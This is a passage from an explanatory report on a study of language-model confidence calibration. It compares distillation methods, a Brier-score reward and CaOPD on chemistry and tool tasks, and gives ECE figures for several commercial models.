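Distillation narrowed the gap between average confidence and accuracy, although they write that it makes overconfidence worse. Average confidence rose, but accuracy rose by more in all eight comparisons. For Qwen3 8B on chemistry, the gap was 59 percentage points before distillation, 48 after SDFT and 13 after SDPO.

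In the same study, the Brier-score reward reduced accuracy far more than Damani and colleagues had found. On chemistry, Qwen3 8B reached 65.8% accuracy with this reward and 74.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Across both models and both tasks, the reward lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 8.7 points, though it also lowered ECE every time. The proof shows only that accuracy and calibration do not conflict for the best possible policy, which training may not reach. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Zhang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method.

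CaOPD's calibration carried over from tools to chemistry, but not from chemistry to tools. When trained on tools, CaOPD had an ECE of 36% on chemistry, compared with 60% for SDFT. When trained on chemistry, it had an ECE of 31% on tools, compared with 33% for SDFT.

Some large commercial models were well calibrated without CaOPD. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve models available in early 2026 on the chemistry questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 83.8%, an accuracy of 83.8% and an ECE of 2.7%, and GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 8.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same accuracy as GPT-5.4 (72%), but its average confidence was 99.7% and its ECE was 27.8%. The developers have not published enough about how they trained these models to explain the difference.
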